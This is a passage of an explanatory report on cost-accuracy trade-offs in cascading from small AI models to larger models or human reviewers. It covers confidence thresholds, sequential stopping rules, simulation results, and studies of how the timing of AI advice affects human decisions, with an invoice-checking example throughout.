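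In the later test on two harder datasets, JEV escalated 74% of pairs, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee. Li and colleagues set these thresholds with 100 labelled examples from each dataset, using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured accuracy. In their earlier data, this rule had cut the risk of losing more than 2 points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

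The cascade is less reliable when JEV is confidently wrong. At a confidence of 0.9 or above, JEV's error rate was 7.9% on test pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, and 1.5% where the better answer was. The equal scores on RewardBench also depend on imperfect labels. On a subset of 400 pairs, one team member checked every pair that either model had apparently got wrong, without seeing the models' answers. By that person's judgments, JEV was 3 points behind.

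#### How many models to chain

If one fast model helps, a chain of three or four might help more. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested this with eight language models, five public benchmarks and nine ways of scoring confidence. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half of the questions to search for the best models and thresholds and the other half to test them, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

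Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models never added more than 0.43 points, and it brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, partly because longer cascades have more thresholds to tune and so overfit more. But even when the search used all the questions for both selection and testing, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

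A formula in the paper explains when escalation by confidence is worthwhile. For a two-model cascade, the accuracy gained over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula subtracts the second term because low confidence is less useful when it flags questions that the second model also gets wrong.

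The formula also applies to a human reviewer. The invoice checker has an accuracy of 0.78 and an AUROC of about 0.69, so with a perfect clerk the average gain is 3.2 percentage points. If the clerk is right on 90% of invoices and tends to err on the same ones as the checker, so that AUROC₂ is also 0.69, the gain falls to 1.5 points.

Bouchard also simulated much better confidence scores, with an AUROC of 0.9. With these scores, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the simulated scores partly reflected how difficult a question was for all the models.

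The costs in these experiments included tokens but not time. The theory would also cover delay if each model took a fixed time per question, but a busy reviewer's delay depends on how many other cases arrive. A cascade also makes every escalated case wait for the first model. A *router* avoids this by choosing a model before any model answers. In a conference abstract for the same project, Bouchard reports that a simple router beat the best cascade on four of the five datasets and suggests that the cost of running the cheap model first is the main limitation. The main text of the full paper does not include that comparison.

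### Escalating before the answer is finished

A system could save more time by escalating as soon as an attempt starts to go wrong. At each step, it would have to choose between handing over now and continuing in order to learn more. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

#### Wald's sequential test

The classic method for weighing latency against correctness is the sequential test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. To decide between two hypotheses, you collect one observation at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

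Suppose the invoice checker works in many small steps, each of which either runs smoothly or produces a warning. Warnings occur in 20% of steps when the final decision will be right and in 40% when it will be wrong. A warning is therefore twice as likely if the decision will be wrong, and a smooth step is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times as likely. The test starts with a ratio of 1, doubles it after each warning and multiplies it by 0.75 after each smooth step. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, it stops when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19. From the start, it takes five warnings in a row to conclude that the decision will be wrong, or 11 smooth steps in a row to conclude that it will be right.

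The test needs roughly 25 to 30 steps on average, while a test with a fixed number of steps and the same error rates would need about 54. In general, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's method to checks by both AI and people. The procedure tests which of two levels the share of correct items in a population is at, so it suits a company auditing its checker more than a company deciding on a single invoice. For each item, it selects an AI check, a human check, or an AI check that a person may then verify. In simulations, it cut costs by up to 39% compared with using only AI or only people, whichever was cheaper.

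#### Shaikh's rule

Shaikh applies the same idea to a small language model that can hand over to a larger one while it is still writing. At each step, the small model has a belief B, the probability that its finished answer will be right. The system learns from past attempts how to update this belief from signals such as the model's uncertainty about the next token. A simple rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer. After t of T steps, the model should escalate if

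B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ the cost of escalating, L the cost of a wrong answer and κ the cost of one step. Without the last term, this is the earlier threshold for an imperfect reviewer. The last term is the cost of the remaining steps, which can include a price for delay.

Suppose an invoice agent takes 40 steps of 10 seconds each. If the penalty for delay is 0.06 units a minute, each step adds 0.01. If the clerk is always right and the penalty for escalating is 1, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 0.833 + 0.40/6 = 0.90 at the start and below 0.833 at the end. Before the agent examines an invoice, its best estimate of being correct is its overall accuracy of 0.78. This is below 0.90, so it would escalate every invoice immediately.

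The rule fails because it ignores the value of waiting. A few more steps might show, at little cost, that an invoice is easy. The optimal rule works backwards from the last step, where the model either answers or escalates. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of escalating with the cost of one more step plus the expected cost of choosing optimally afterwards. Shaikh proves that the optimal rule also has a threshold at every step if the signals are independent given whether the answer will be right. The thresholds need not rise steadily over time, although an earlier draft claimed that they do.

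Shaikh tested the rules on 40,000 simulated questions. The small model was right on 60% of them and the larger one on 90%. An attempt took 40 steps, and the penalties were 0.002 per step, 0.15 per escalation and 1 per error.

| Policy | Accuracy | Cost of steps and escalations | Total cost with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Larger model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
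| Simple rule | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Finish, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Optimal rule | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

The simple rule escalated 62% of questions at the first step. The optimal rule kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where the threshold rose to 0.75. This rule was barely better than one well-chosen constant threshold, which is much easier to use. The combined systems beat the larger model only because the simulation made that model equally reliable on easy and difficult questions. Shaikh warns against drawing any conclusions from this result.

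The one test on real models used 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand tasks over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Alone, the smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one solved 80.9%. The larger model solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so its success depended on task difficulty.

With a constant threshold of 0.5, the smaller model escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The system solved 74.7% of tasks and generated 2% fewer tokens than the smaller model alone. A system that always finished the first answer before deciding whether to escalate needed 41% more tokens than the smaller model to solve 75%. But these counts weight tokens from both models equally, although the larger model uses more computation per token. Shaikh also reports tokens, not seconds, and did not test the optimal rule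 on real models.

Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence. The belief's AUROC was 0.51 at the start of an answer, no better than chance, and rose to 0.76 by the end.

### How timing affects the reviewer

The total costs above assume that a person decides equally well regardless of how quickly the advice arrives or how long the queue is. The evidence on both points is limited.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) studied 17 people who watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and classified objects on the ground as targets or non-targets. An AI showed its answer by colouring a frame around the object. In half the blocks, the AI answered instantly and was right 78% of the time. In the other half, it answered after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. People had 2.5 seconds to respond, and later responses counted as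 misses, so the study measured accuracy within a deadline.

| | Instant AI, 78% right | Delayed AI, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice causes "blind compliance", while a delay gives people time to form their own view. The experiment cannot establish this, because the slower AI was also the more accurate one. When the advice took 1.6 seconds, people also had only 0.9 seconds left before the deadline, so some of the errors with the delayed AI may have been late answers. Baker and colleagues say that the workload was the same throughout, but elsewhere they describe the blocks as alternating between low and high workload.

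Weighting the two rows by how often each AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 79% with the instant AI and 87% with the delayed one. People did about as well with the instant AI as it would have done alone, and slightly worse with the delayed AI than it would have done alone.

The study simulated teams by combining the recorded answers of eight people. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74% of the time with the instant AI and 100% of the time with the delayed one. The simulations cover millions of team decisions, but the delayed AI was wrong on only about 15 of its 150 trials, so the 100% figure is based on very few distinct situations.

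An online experiment on detecting deepfakes, *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, compared advice shown during the decision with advice shown after people had made a first judgement. The advice improved detection, but its timing did not affect performance. How much people agreed with the AI depended on how capable they expected it to be. The two tasks are too different for this result to refute the drone study, but it is a reason not to assume that delaying advice will help.

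Neither comparison tested time pressure itself, which would require varying the deadline while keeping the AI the same. For the invoice company, the pressure comes from the queue. Suppose the clerk is always right at 20 escalations an hour but hurries at 40 and is right only 95% of the time. Escalating 400 invoices then adds 20 mistakes and raises the total cost from 1,120 to 1,240, compared with 1,068 for escalating 200. The company can look for this effect by auditing the clerk's decisions from busy and quiet hours. It should compare invoices at the same confidence level, because busy hours may also bring harder invoices.
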